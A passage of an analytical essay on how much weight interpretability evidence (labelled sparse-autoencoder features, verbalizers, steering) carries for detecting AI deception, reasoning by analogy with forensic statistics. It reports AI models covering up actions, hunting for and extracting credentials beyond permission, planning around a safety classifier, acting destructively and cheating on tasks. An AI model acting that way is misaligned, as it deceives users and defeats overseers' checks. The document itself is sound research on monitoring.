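$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{deceiving}, T)}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{not deceiving}, T)}$$

When the text openly discusses how to avoid suspicion, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is their ratio. Features can add more when the text is innocuous, as in the permissions case, but it is then harder to tell from the text whether the reason for the match is deceptive or innocent.

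### What a verbalizer can establish

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic builds its verbalizers. The verbalizer $V$ starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a single activation vector $h$ in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. A second network, the reconstructor $R$, receives only those passages and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the pair for making the following error small:

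$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

This formula doesn't require the passages to be true, or even readable. To make them readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a text, and they admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness".

The resulting descriptions are often wrong in detail. For example, the verbalizer's description of a passage on Korean historical records included a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were right more often than claims that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. All these results concern claims that anyone can check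 against the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the results do not cover claims about the model's own thinking, such as a description of a model trying to avoid detection.

They do have indirect evidence on one such claim, that a model suspects it is being tested. They reasoned that the suspicion should be more common in evaluations than in real use, rise and fall as they steered the model towards or away from it, and weaken when they made test prompts more realistic. Mentions of testing in the verbalizer's output generally changed as predicted. They also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the verbalizer had found the right concept even though nobody was testing the model.

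Anthropic warns that the verbalizer may invent details in these descriptions, but regards consistent mention of a concept, especially across several tokens, as "solid evidence" that the activations represent the concept. This standard is reasonable, and the confabulation results support it. Agreement between a feature and the verbalizer further strengthens the evidence that the concept is represented, because the two methods have different flaws. Their agreement is much weaker evidence of an act, because harmless text about deception can activate both, as it did the two deception features in the running example.

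The timing of a match can help separate the concept from the act. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report the tool's results accurately. The verbalizer's output referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not at earlier ones. The researchers concluded that the model was "registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive". A separate method, which traces the influence of individual features on an output, indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied mostly on its own answer. A safety team that knew only that "deception" had appeared somewhere in the transcript could easily have concluded that the model was planning to deceive.

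### What steering adds to a label

A feature might fire because the model recognises deception or because the feature helps produce it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that the two may be hard to distinguish reliably, but that a method which flags both would still help to catch the dangerous one. That is a good argument for using labelled features to choose which transcripts a person should read. A safety case needs to distinguish them, because recognising deception may make a model safer.

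Steering can show whether a feature influences behaviour and in which direction. Anthropic tried it on a transcript in which a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change to the code. The model reported that it lacked the credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired at intervals and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

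When Anthropic amplified the feature, the model searched for credentials less. It stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Subtracting the feature also made the search less common, but because the model did not consider the risky route and pursued the task by ordinary means. The label identified the topic correctly, but a reader might guess from it that the feature drove the search and that amplifying it would make the search more common. In Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, amplifying a related feature for security vulnerabilities made the model write code with a dangerous memory error.

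Anthropic suggests that such features both represent a forbidden action and carry a negative connotation. On this account, weak amplification brings the action to mind and can make it more likely, while strong amplification triggers guilt or refusal. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misconduct before refusals took over at higher strengths. As further support, Anthropic found that the ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all negative, including "disgusted" and "enraged", although even the closest were not very similar to it.

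If this account is right, a match could be evidence of good behaviour. Suppose the feature fires in 60% of transcripts in which a model searches for credentials and in 80% of those in which it considers searching but refuses. These invented figures give a likelihood ratio of 0.75, which favours refusal. A match would still favour a search over ordinary work, where the feature rarely fires.

Labels that sound harmless can matter too, so monitoring only for alarming ones can miss warning signs. Anthropic took real transcripts in which the model had taken a destructive action without permission, such as deleting files, cut them off just before the action, and had the model continue from there many times. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering,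 positive emotions were also more active on average before destructive actions than before comparable pauses for thought.

These experiments provide stronger evidence than labels alone. They show that a feature influences a behaviour rather than merely accompanying it, and the subtraction test suggests that the model drew on the "unsafe and risky code" feature when it thought of searching for credentials. They do not show what a feature did in any other transcript. Steering adds the same vector at every token, at a strength the researcher chooses, while a feature that fires naturally does so on some tokens and to varying degrees. An effect on behaviour also does not establish intent, because a feature could make concealment more likely by prompting a plan to mislead someone or by triggering a learnt habit of deleting temporary files. Anthropic reports no steering test of the concealment features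 in the two cover-ups, where such a test would be most useful.

### From an act to a disposition

We can infer little about a model's disposition from a proven act of deception until we know how many transcripts the developer searched to find it. Suppose the team in the running example confirms that its model was deceiving someone in the transcript where the feature fired, and reliable checks find no deception in the other 999,999. A model that deceives once in a thousand transcripts would have produced about 1,000 cases, while one that deceives once in a million would have produced about one. Finding only one case therefore overwhelmingly favours the rarer tendency. If the team had instead read one transcript, chosen at random, and found deception in it, the likelihood ratio would be 1,000 in favour of the more frequent tendency.

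Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups by Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and Anthropic found no clear case from the final version. Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher in settings where a cover-up is a more obvious option. A disposition always depends on the circumstances and the model version, so a match in an early version is only indirect evidence about the version a safety case covers.

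The kind of disposition matters too. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means rather than pursuing a hidden goal of its own. A concealment feature provides little evidence for either explanation, because it would probably fire in both cases.

A more direct approach is to compare how versions of a model behave. Anthropic had two versions continue transcripts that led up to various kinds of misconduct. One was the pretrained model, which had only learnt to predict text, and the other was the final model, which had been trained further to be an assistant. The final model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often, while its rates of deception and destructive actions were modestly lower. Anthropic then looked for features that could explain these differences, but found no clear relation between a feature's effect under steering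 and the change in its activity over the later training. Searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour sometimes worked better.

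## What happens to the weight when many features share the label?

Shoeprint examiners sort the details of a print into two kinds. Class characteristics, such as the size and tread design of a sole, come from the factory, so many shoes share them. Individual characteristics are the cuts, scratches and gouges that one shoe picks up in use. SWGTREAD (2011), an American working group of shoeprint and tyre-track examiners, also counts a piece of chewing gum stuck to the sole as an individual characteristic.

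A match on class characteristics is usable evidence if someone counts the other shoes that would match. If one person in 100 wears that model in that size, the LR for the suspect's shoe against a stranger's is about 100. In its 2016 report on forensic evidence, PCAST, a council of scientists that advised the US president, judged that such frequencies were not especially hard to estimate. A single cut in a shoe may be far stronger evidence than its size, but PCAST was much harsher about examiners who claim to recognise one particular shoe from such a cut, because it could find no properly designed study of how often they are right.

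"Deception-related" is a class characteristic, like "size 12 trainer" for a shoe. A team that reports only that a deception-related feature fired hasn't said which feature it was. The nearest thing to an individual characteristic would be a match on one numbered feature in one dictionary, with hit and false-alarm rates measured for that feature. Reporting only the class loses less evidential weight when label specificity is high, meaning that the label fits few features and few innocent situations.

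### Counting deception features

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) selected 1,598 features from publicly available sparse autoencoders to build a lie detector. They took every feature whose label matched a list of keywords.

The list of search terms was broad. It includes "deceive", "fraud" and "perjur", but also "trust", "evidence", "proof", "verdict" and "juggle". The truncated stems suggest that the search matched parts of words. If so, "fib" would also have matched any label containing "fibre". A stricter reader would count fewer features as related to deception. The broad list did little harm in Cundy and Gleave's work, because they then trained a classifier that could give irrelevant features little weight (though it still did worse than a detector trained on the raw activations). A safety team that searches a catalogue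 of labels for "deception" and checks which features fired has no classifier to discount the irrelevant ones.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) steered more than 100 deception-related features to try to stop a Llama model from lying about its role in a game. They also looked at features of a Gemma model, with labels such as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". The first two labels are nearly synonymous, and the last two describe things that are far more common in the text a model processes than in its own behavior.

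Many features share a label partly because of feature splitting. As Barez and colleagues explain, a single feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A feature that fires on the word "bank" in any sense may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. A deception feature presumably splits into features for phishing, adultery, bluffing at cards and so on, and a labeller will label each with some word for dishonesty. The number of features that share a label therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which somebody chose for other reasons. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet ranged from 1 million to 34 million features.

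Dictionaries also contain duplicates, where two or more features represent much the same concept. The set of features sharing a label can also change when the SAE is retrained. Barez and colleagues report that if researchers train the same SAE from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features recur, although broader clusters of meaning are more stable. A second dictionary would probably still have many deception features, but many of them would be different from those in the first.

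Splitting can make a match look like much stronger evidence than it is. Suppose a small dictionary has one deception feature, which fires in 90% of deceptive transcripts and 10% of harmless ones, so its LR is 9. In a larger dictionary, it splits into 100 features that divide those transcripts equally, with no overlap. Each new feature fires in only 0.1% of harmless transcripts. A team that knew this figure and assumed the feature fires in nearly all deceptive transcripts would put the LR at almost 1,000. But each new feature fires in only 0.9% of deceptive transcripts. Splitting divided both rates by 100, so the LR is still 9.

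### The chance that something fires

Now suppose the team searched all $N$ deception-related features, without choosing one in advance, and reported one that had fired. The evidence is then that at least one of the $N$ features fired, and its false-alarm rate is the chance that at least one fires in a harmless transcript.

Let each feature fire in a share $f$ of harmless transcripts. A given feature stays silent with probability $1-f$. If the features are independent, all $N$ stay silent with probability $(1-f)^N$, so the chance that at least one fires is

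$$1-(1-f)^N$$

With Cundy and Gleave's 1,598 features and an invented rate of one harmless transcript in 1,000 for each, this comes to

$$1-0.999^{1598} \approx 0.80$$

At least one deception feature fires in about 80% of harmless transcripts. Since the hit rate cannot exceed 100%, the likelihood ratio (LR) for seeing any of them fire cannot exceed 1/0.80, or 1.25, which is about one deciban. A single one of these features, considered alone, would have an LR of 900 if its hit rate were 0.9.

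The result depends heavily on the number of features and how often each one fires. With 100 features instead of 1,598, the false-alarm rate is 9.5% and the LR can reach about 10. If each of the 1,598 features fired in 1% of harmless transcripts, as the feature in the running example does in ordinary work, only about one harmless transcript in nine million would contain no match. The team has a million transcripts, so it would probably find a deception feature firing in all of them.

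The same arithmetic applies to wire cutters. To find out whether a tool cut a wire, an examiner cuts sheet metal with the tool and slides the wire along the fresh cut, looking for the place where the scratches line up. Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024) point out in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* that this involves many comparisons, though the examiner reports one conclusion. A wire 2 mm thick fits 7.5 times along a 15 mm blade, and the blade has two sides, so there are at least 15 separate chances to find a coincidental match. Vanderplas and colleagues estimate a false-match rate of 2% for a single comparison, using studies of bullets and firing pins because they found none for wires. Over 15 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is 26%.

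A search through features makes more comparisons than the number of features suggests, because it checks each feature on every token, and a transcript contains thousands of tokens. If the tokens are independent, a feature that fires by chance on one token in a million will fire somewhere in about 1% of harmless 10,000-token transcripts. A false-alarm rate measured on short test passages will therefore be too low for long transcripts, even for a single feature.

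### When the features overlap

Features with similar labels are unlikely to be independent, so the 80% figure is only a starting point. Vanderplas and colleagues have the same difficulty with wire comparisons. A computer that slides the wire along one pixel at a time makes about 40,000 comparisons, but neighbouring positions use nearly all the same scratches. They conclude that the effective number of comparisons is between 15 and 40,000, a range too wide to be much help to a jury.

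The table shows how much the overlap can matter. Every row has 1,598 features, each firing in 0.1% of harmless transcripts, and the rows differ only in how those firings overlap.

| Pattern of firing in harmless transcripts | Chance that at least one fires | Highest possible LR |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature is independent | 80% | 1.25 |
| 100 independent groups, with all features in a group firing together | 9.5% | 10.5 |
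| Features fire only in the one transcript in 50 that is about deception | 2% | 50 |
| All 1,598 fire together | 0.1% | 1,000 |

If all the features are copies of one another, searching them is the same as searching one feature, so the search doesn't reduce the weight of a matching label.

The third row is probably the most realistic, since what deception features mainly have in common is that they fire on text about deception. In this row, each feature fires in 5% of harmless transcripts about deception and never in ordinary work, which again averages 0.1% across all harmless transcripts. With 1,598 features firing independently, at least one is practically certain to fire in any transcript about deception. The search therefore tests only whether a transcript is about deception. Like a single feature that detects the concept perfectly, it is limited to an LR of 50 against harmless transcripts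 as a whole and 1 against harmless text about deception.

However, features that have split from a common parent may fire in place of one another rather than together, which makes the false-alarm rate higher than it would be if they fired independently. If a thousand features each fired in 0.1% of harmless transcripts, and no two fired in the same one, every harmless transcript would produce a false alarm.

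The team can run the whole class of features over a large set of harmless transcripts and measure the fraction in which at least one fires. It doesn't have to work out how the features are correlated, because that fraction already reflects every correlation, known or unknown, in transcripts of that kind.

### Naming the feature first

If the team instead picks one feature before looking at the transcript, and that feature fires, the other 1,597 don't affect the false-alarm rate. With a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, the likelihood ratio is again 900.

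It may seem odd that the same feature, firing in the same transcript, should be worth 900 or almost nothing depending on what somebody wrote down beforehand. The difference comes from what the team knows about the feature. Suppose that exactly one of the $N$ features is a real detector, which fires in a share $h$ of deceptive transcripts, and that the others fire at the rate $f$ whatever the model is doing. In harmless transcripts the detector also fires at the rate $f$. If the team knows which feature is the detector, and it fires, the LR is $h/f$. If the team has no idea which one it is, and exactly one of the 1,598 features fires, the LR is approximately

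$$\frac{h}{Nf} + (1-h) = \frac{0.9}{1.598} + 0.1 \approx 0.66$$

The first term is small because the feature that fired has only one chance in $N$ of being the detector. The second covers the case in which the detector didn't fire and another feature fired by chance. The total is below 1, so the match is slight evidence that the transcript is harmless. A harmless transcript sets off an average of 1.6 of these features by chance, and a deceptive one should usually set off the detector as well, so a single match is a little less than the team should expect from deception.

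So knowing the features' rates restores the weight. A team that had measured those rates on other transcripts could consult them after the search without losing any weight, as long as it also accounted for the good detectors that did not fire. Naming the feature in advance is a safeguard, because it shows outsiders that the team did not choose it just because it fired. The team can also name several features. Five independent features, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, have a combined rate of about 0.5%, which still allows an LR of up to 200.

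A team that names a feature in advance will miss some cases. Barez and colleagues describe a flaw called feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one fires in its place. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. A general "deception" feature might miss a case of insider trading for the same reason. The feature's hit rate would then be lower than its label suggests, and the LR would fall in proportion. If the developer trains a new dictionary, the named feature may no longer exist, and the team would have to choose and measure a new one.

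### The dispute over DNA database searches

Police sometimes have a DNA trace but no suspect, so they run the trace through a database of profiles and arrest the person who matches. Statisticians have argued about whether the search weakens the evidence. According to *DNA Database Searches*, a law review article, a committee of the US National Research Council proposed in 1992 that such a match should lead only to further tests on a new sample, and that the jury should not hear about the original match. *Statistical Issues*, a chapter in the council's second report in 1996, recommended multiplying the match probability by the number of profiles in the database, which divides the LR by the same number. A match with an LR of a million, found by searching 1,000 profiles, would then have an LR of 1,000.

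Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, rejected this kind of reasoning, which others had proposed. They imagined a database of everyone on earth. If exactly one person in it matches, and the laboratory has made no mistake, that person left the trace. Yet the search was certain to find a match, so the adjustment would give that match no weight. They also imagined a defence lawyer whose client had become a suspect for other reasons and then matched. Under the adjustment, the lawyer could insist on a database search and, if it found nobody else, argue that the case had become weaker. In their view, a search that eliminates other people slightly strengthens the evidence against the one who matches.

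They traced the disagreement to two different questions. Suppose that 10 million people are equally likely to have left a trace, 1,000 of them are in the database, the match probability is one in a million, and exactly one person in the database matches. For the proposition that this person left the trace, the LR is about a million and the prior odds are about 1 to 10 million, so the posterior odds are about 1 to 10. For the proposition that somebody in the database left it, the LR is only 1,000, but the prior odds are 1,000 times higher, so the posterior odds are again about 1 to 10. The adjustment gives a correct LR for the second proposition, but a court is trying one person, and Balding and Donnelly observe that the people in the database are "not collectively on trial".

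If searching a database doesn't weaken a DNA match, perhaps a safety team's search through 1,598 dictionary features doesn't weaken a feature match either.

The parallel fails because a database search compares many suspects with one trace, whereas a feature search runs many tests on one suspect. The proposition is that the model deceived someone, and a match on any of the 1,598 features would have counted as evidence for that proposition, so the features have to be assessed collectively. The LR for "somebody in the database left the trace" is $1/(Np)$, where $p$ is the match probability, and the main term for the feature search was $h/(Nf)$, which has the same form. In the DNA case, a larger database also raises the prior odds that the source is in it, which compensates for the smaller LR. A larger feature dictionary has no such compensating effect, because it doesn't make the model any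 more likely to have deceived someone.

A second difference is that eliminating people strengthens the evidence in Balding and Donnelly's search. If one person left the trace, ruling out some people makes the remaining ones more likely to have left it. Features aren't alternatives in this way, so finding 1,597 deception features inactive doesn't make the remaining one any more likely to be right.

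The wire is a better parallel, since all 15 comparisons concern the same tool. Balding and Donnelly object to corrections for multiple testing partly because the extra tests concern people who are not before the court. That objection doesn't apply when every test is on the same suspect. Vanderplas and colleagues also apply their formula to database searches, where the objection seems right. They recommend that an examiner who searches a database report how many items it held, how many results came back and how many of those someone examined by hand, and this advice holds in both cases.

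In the running example, the true counterpart to the database search is the search through transcripts. If the team runs one named feature over a million transcripts, each transcript plays the role of a separate suspect, and searching the others doesn't reduce the LR for the one that matches. Balding and Donnelly reach the same conclusion about a similar case, in which police compare one person's profile with traces from many unsolved crimes. The million transcripts affect the prior odds rather than the LR.

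### Several matches at once

When several deception features fire together, their LRs should not simply be multiplied. The best-known warning against such multiplication is the Supreme Court of California's decision in *People v. Collins* (1968). In 1964 someone pushed over a woman in an alley in Los Angeles and took her purse. Witnesses described a white woman with a blonde ponytail who got into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. The police arrested a couple who fit the description. The victim could not identify the woman and had never seen the man, so the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain that the probabilities of independent events multiply.

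The prosecutor then supplied probabilities for six characteristics himself, including one in four for a man having a moustache, one in ten for a Black man having a beard, and one in ten for a car being partly yellow. The product of all six was one in 12 million. The jury convicted, and the court reversed the man's conviction. It found no evidence for any of the six figures and no proof that the characteristics were independent. It noted that most men with beards probably have moustaches too.

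Multiplying one in four for a moustache by one in ten for a beard gives one in 40 for having both. If nine in ten bearded men also have a moustache, the true figure is nine in 100, or about one in 11. Correcting this one pair changes the overall figure from one in 12 million to about one in 3.3 million, without adjusting the other four characteristics.

The court also showed that the prosecutor's figure, even if correct, would have proved much less than he thought. In an appendix, it used $1-(1-p)^N$, the formula for the feature search, with $N$ as the number of couples who might have been in the area. If $N$ was close to 12 million and at least one couple fitted the description, the chance that another couple did too was about 41%.

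Shoeprint examiners faced the same problem as in Collins. PCAST discusses a mathematical model in which two shoes have a 1 in 16,000 chance of sharing one accidental mark and a 1 in 683 billion chance of sharing three. 683 billion is roughly 16,000 cubed, divided by the six possible orders of three marks. PCAST objected that the model assumed the marks were independent and did not test the assumption.

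The correct rule for two matches, $A$ and $B$, replaces the second LR with one that takes the first match as known:

$$\mathrm{LR}(A \text{ and } B) = \mathrm{LR}(A) \times \mathrm{LR}(B \text{ given } A)$$

where

$$\mathrm{LR}(B \text{ given } A) = \frac{P(B \mid A, \text{deceiving})}{P(B \mid A, \text{not deceiving})}$$

Suppose two near-duplicates of the feature in the running example, $A$ and $B$, each have an LR of 90 against ordinary work. When $A$ fires, $B$ also fires 98% of the time if the model is deceiving and 95% of the time if it isn't. The LR for $B$ given $A$ is then 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, so the two matches together have an LR of about 93. Multiplying the separate LRs would give 8,100, which overstates the evidence by a factor of 87.

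A near-duplicate feature can change the LR more by not firing than by firing. If $A$ fires and $B$ does not, the second factor is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, and the LR falls from 90 to 36. A team that lists only the features that fired would miss this reduction.

The error becomes very large when many features match. If 1,598 features fire independently, each in 0.1% of harmless transcripts, ten or more will fire together in about seven harmless transcripts in a million. Ten matches could then have an LR of around 140,000. In the third pattern in the table, the features have the same labels and individual rates but fire only in text about deception, and an average harmless transcript on that subject sets off about 80 of them. Ten or more matches would then occur in about 2% of all harmless transcripts, so the LR could not exceed 50.

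In the permissions incident with Claude Mythos Preview, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired together as the model planned its workaround. Together they may be worth little more than one piece of evidence, since a plan to get round a safety classifier could easily activate all three.

To find out, researchers could start by comparing the features' directions and counting how often they fire together, the two checks that Barez and colleagues recommend for detecting duplicates. A count on general text is not enough, because the formula requires the overlap in deceptive and in harmless transcripts separately. Harmless transcripts are plentiful, but measuring the overlap in deceptive ones requires many transcripts in which the model is known to be deceiving someone. Estimating how often three features fire together takes more of these transcripts than estimating how often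 one fires.

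## What if the label is wrong?

The DNA calculations so far have left out laboratory error. Laboratories sometimes swap samples or misread results, and when a calculation includes these errors, their rate can matter far more than the rarity of the profile. A feature's label can also be wrong, which has a similar effect on the likelihood ratio (LR).

### The ceiling set by laboratory error

*False positives in DNA identification 3*, a post on the blog Probably?, derives the effect step by step from a formula published in 2003. The evidence is now the laboratory's report of a match. Either the two profiles match, or they differ and the laboratory has made a mistake. Let $m$ be the random match probability, and let $e$ be the probability that the laboratory reports a match between profiles that differ.

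If the suspect left the trace, the profiles match, and the derivation assumes that the laboratory always reports a real match. The probability of a report is then 1. If somebody else left the trace, the profiles match by coincidence with probability $m$. Otherwise, with probability $1-m$, they differ, and the laboratory reports a match anyway with probability $e$. The LR is therefore

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{1}{m + (1-m)\,e}$$

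With a random match probability of one in a million and an error rate of 1%, this comes to

$$\frac{1}{0.000001 + 0.999999 \times 0.01} \approx 100$$

Without laboratory error, the LR for a one-in-a-million profile would be a million. With an error rate $e$ of one in 100, it is about 100, because the LR cannot exceed $1/e$. The LR for a one-in-a-billion profile is also about 100, and even a crude test with a random match probability of one in 1,000 reaches 91. Cutting the error rate to one in 10,000 raises the LR for the one-in-a-million profile to about 9,900.

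Repeating the test lowers the error rate only if the second test avoids the first one's mistake. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of raping a child, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. A DNA test had matched him to the semen. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA fully from the rapist's, and the mixture looked like Durham's profile. Anyone who read the mixture the same way would have found the same match. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997.

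### From 90 to 29

A wrong label is the same kind of mistake as the one that led to Durham's conviction, because the label stays wrong in every transcript the team reads. The mistake matters when the team has not measured the feature's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and assumes that the feature fires on deception because somebody labelled it "deception".

Suppose that the label in the running example is right with probability 0.7. If it is right, the feature fires in 90% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of transcripts of ordinary work, as before. If it is wrong, the feature responds to something unrelated and fires in 5% of transcripts whatever the model is doing. Then

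$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.05}{0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.645}{0.022} \approx 29$$

A 30% chance that the label is wrong reduces the LR by two-thirds. Most of the loss comes from the denominator, where the possibility of a wrong label contributes 0.015 of the 0.022. Even if a correctly labelled feature never fired in ordinary work, the LR could not exceed 0.645/0.015, or 43. This ceiling corresponds to the laboratory's $1/e$.

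Averaging the two LRs, with a weight of 0.7 on 90 and 0.3 on 1, gives 63. This is too high because a mislabelled feature fires five times as often in ordinary work as a correctly labelled one, so a false alarm is more likely to come from a mislabelled feature. The average would be correct if the team had measured the feature's false-alarm rate at 1% and still gave the label a 0.7 probability of being right. Measuring the rate takes little effort, and a result of 1% would more than double the LR.

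The table shows how the LR depends on the label's reliability and on how often the feature would fire if the label were wrong.

| Probability that the label is right | Fires in 0.1% of transcripts if wrong | Fires in 5% if wrong | Fires in 50% if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 89 | 58 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 86 | 29 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 82 | 16 | 2.7 |

Doubt about a label weakens the evidence only slightly if the feature would rarely fire were the label wrong, because the feature firing is then a sign that the label is right. The doubt matters most for features that fire often. It also matters less when the evidence was already weak. For example, when the alternative explanation is harmless text about deception, the likelihood ratio falls only from 1.8 to 1.77.

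The figure of 0.7 is invented, and nobody can look up the true one. *DECODE* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing bad labels, points out that features have no correct explanation to check a label against, and that different scoring methods can disagree about the same label. Researchers have still found several ways labels go wrong, some of which make the real hit rate lower than the label suggests and some of which make the real false-alarm rate higher.

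### Labels that are too broad

A label is too broad when the feature responds to only part of what the label describes. Dugan and colleagues imagine a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the sample follows "Hello", the language model that writes the labels will probably leave out the condition and describe the feature as firing on "Tom". That label will get a perfect score, because the test passages come from the same sample.

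Dugan and colleagues describe such labels as high in recall and low in precision, meaning they cover the text on which the feature fires and a good deal of other text. When they checked labels against exact text patterns, roughly half were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

A standard scoring test often fails to detect a wrong label. Suppose a feature fires only on phishing emails but is labelled "deception". A judge uses the label to tell 50 passages that activate the feature from 50 random ones. Phishing emails are all deceptive, so the judge gets those 50 right. If one random passage is also about deception, the judge gets only that one wrong and scores 99 out of 100. The test contains almost no passages about other kinds of deception, such as affairs, bluffs or forged accounts, which could show that the label is too broad. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026)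 recounts the same criticism, that these scores depend too heavily on recall and so favour broad labels even when they are inaccurate.

A better way to expose a broad label is to write new text from it and see whether the feature fires. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 300 features from each of two layers in three models. For each feature, a language model used only the default Neuronpedia label to write ten sentences intended to activate the feature strongly. A sentence succeeded if it pushed the feature above half its highest recorded activation. Depending on the model and layer, between 16% and 38% of the sentences succeeded. Success rates were mostly higher with labels written by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranging from 19% to 56%.

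The threshold is demanding, since a sentence that activates the feature weakly counts as a failure. But the default labels also did poorly on an easier test, in which a model wrote five sentences to fit the label and five neutral ones. A label passed if the sentences written to fit it activated the feature more strongly, on average, than the neutral ones. Between 38% and 70% of default labels passed, again depending on the model and layer.

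One feature in Gemma 2 9B had a default label about coding syntax and web development, but a sentence about an HTML button, written from that label, did not activate it. He and colleagues trained their own labelling model, which linked the feature to the programming language Dart. A sentence written from the new label activated the feature more strongly than any previously recorded text. GPT-5 labelled another feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but the trigger seems to have been the word "Hates" in film titles. He and colleagues picked these examples to show off their method. Although they had trained it to write labels that pass this kind of test, only 27% to 58% of the sentences written from its labels passed.

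An over-broad label mostly affects the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is the share of deceptive transcripts in which the feature fires. If the "deception" feature responds only to phishing, that share might be 10% instead of 90%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio is then 10 instead of 90.

### Features that miss their own concept

Even a perfect label would not help if the feature fired unreliably. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably features fire without using labels. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it for ten new ones of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it to any degree. In early trials they also included the automatic label in the prompt, but this made the new passages less likely to activate the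 feature, which they attribute to the labels being too general.

Tian and colleagues sampled features from a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and found 1,347 with label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the passages were at fault, they asked people to compare texts with a feature's known examples, without telling them where each text came from. The judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it.

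Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but they found only 82 out of 1,347, or 6%. That is reassuring for common features, but they tested only features that fired often enough to supply 15 passages from 2 million tokens and that still fired when the passages were shortened. In the million-feature dictionaries, these conditions excluded 79% of features. A feature for a model concealing its actions is probably rare and dependent on a long context, so the study would probably have left it out.

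Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of a million. The decline appeared in all seven types of autoencoder tested. We can't be confident that this trend continues in dictionaries of tens of millions of features, but a developer with one that large has reason to measure sensitivity for itself. If a feature misses half the deceptive transcripts it would otherwise catch, and its false-alarm rate stays the same, its likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 45.

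### Labels that are too narrow

A label can also be too narrow, so that the feature fires on things the label leaves out. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports several examples in Llama 3.1 8B. A feature labelled "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and asked the model to continue a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, it used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fired on text about a photographer setting a camera's exposure.

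These faults raise the false-alarm rate, and a narrow label can also lead a team to measure that rate on the wrong reference population. A team that tested the coffee feature on restaurant reviews would find almost no false alarms and might then apply that low rate to an undertaker's emails.

Ronge and colleagues tested a small number of features by hand, so their examples show what can happen and not how often.

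Labels are often too narrow to cover weak activations, because many labels mainly describe the text on which the feature fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues found that a feature for transport infrastructure fired strongly on trains and tunnels, and weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests several reasons why features become less specific as activation weakens. The model may use activation strength to represent its confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The autoencoder may have separated the concepts imperfectly, or other features may interfere because their directions overlap. The label may also be slightly wrong, with the error showing only in passages that activate the feature weakly. The paper treats this as a minor concern because the strongest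 activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, but that is less reassuring when a team's evidence is a weak activation.

The running example shows how large the difference can be. Before any allowance for label error, weak firing had an LR of 33 against ordinary work and strong firing had an LR of 600. Suppose that a wrong label is wrong mostly about weak activations, so that the 5% of transcripts in which the mislabelled feature fires consist of 4.9% with weak firing and 0.1% with strong firing. With the label right with probability 0.7, the LR for weak firing falls to

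$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.30 + 0.3 \times 0.049}{0.7 \times 0.009 + 0.3 \times 0.049} \approx 11$$

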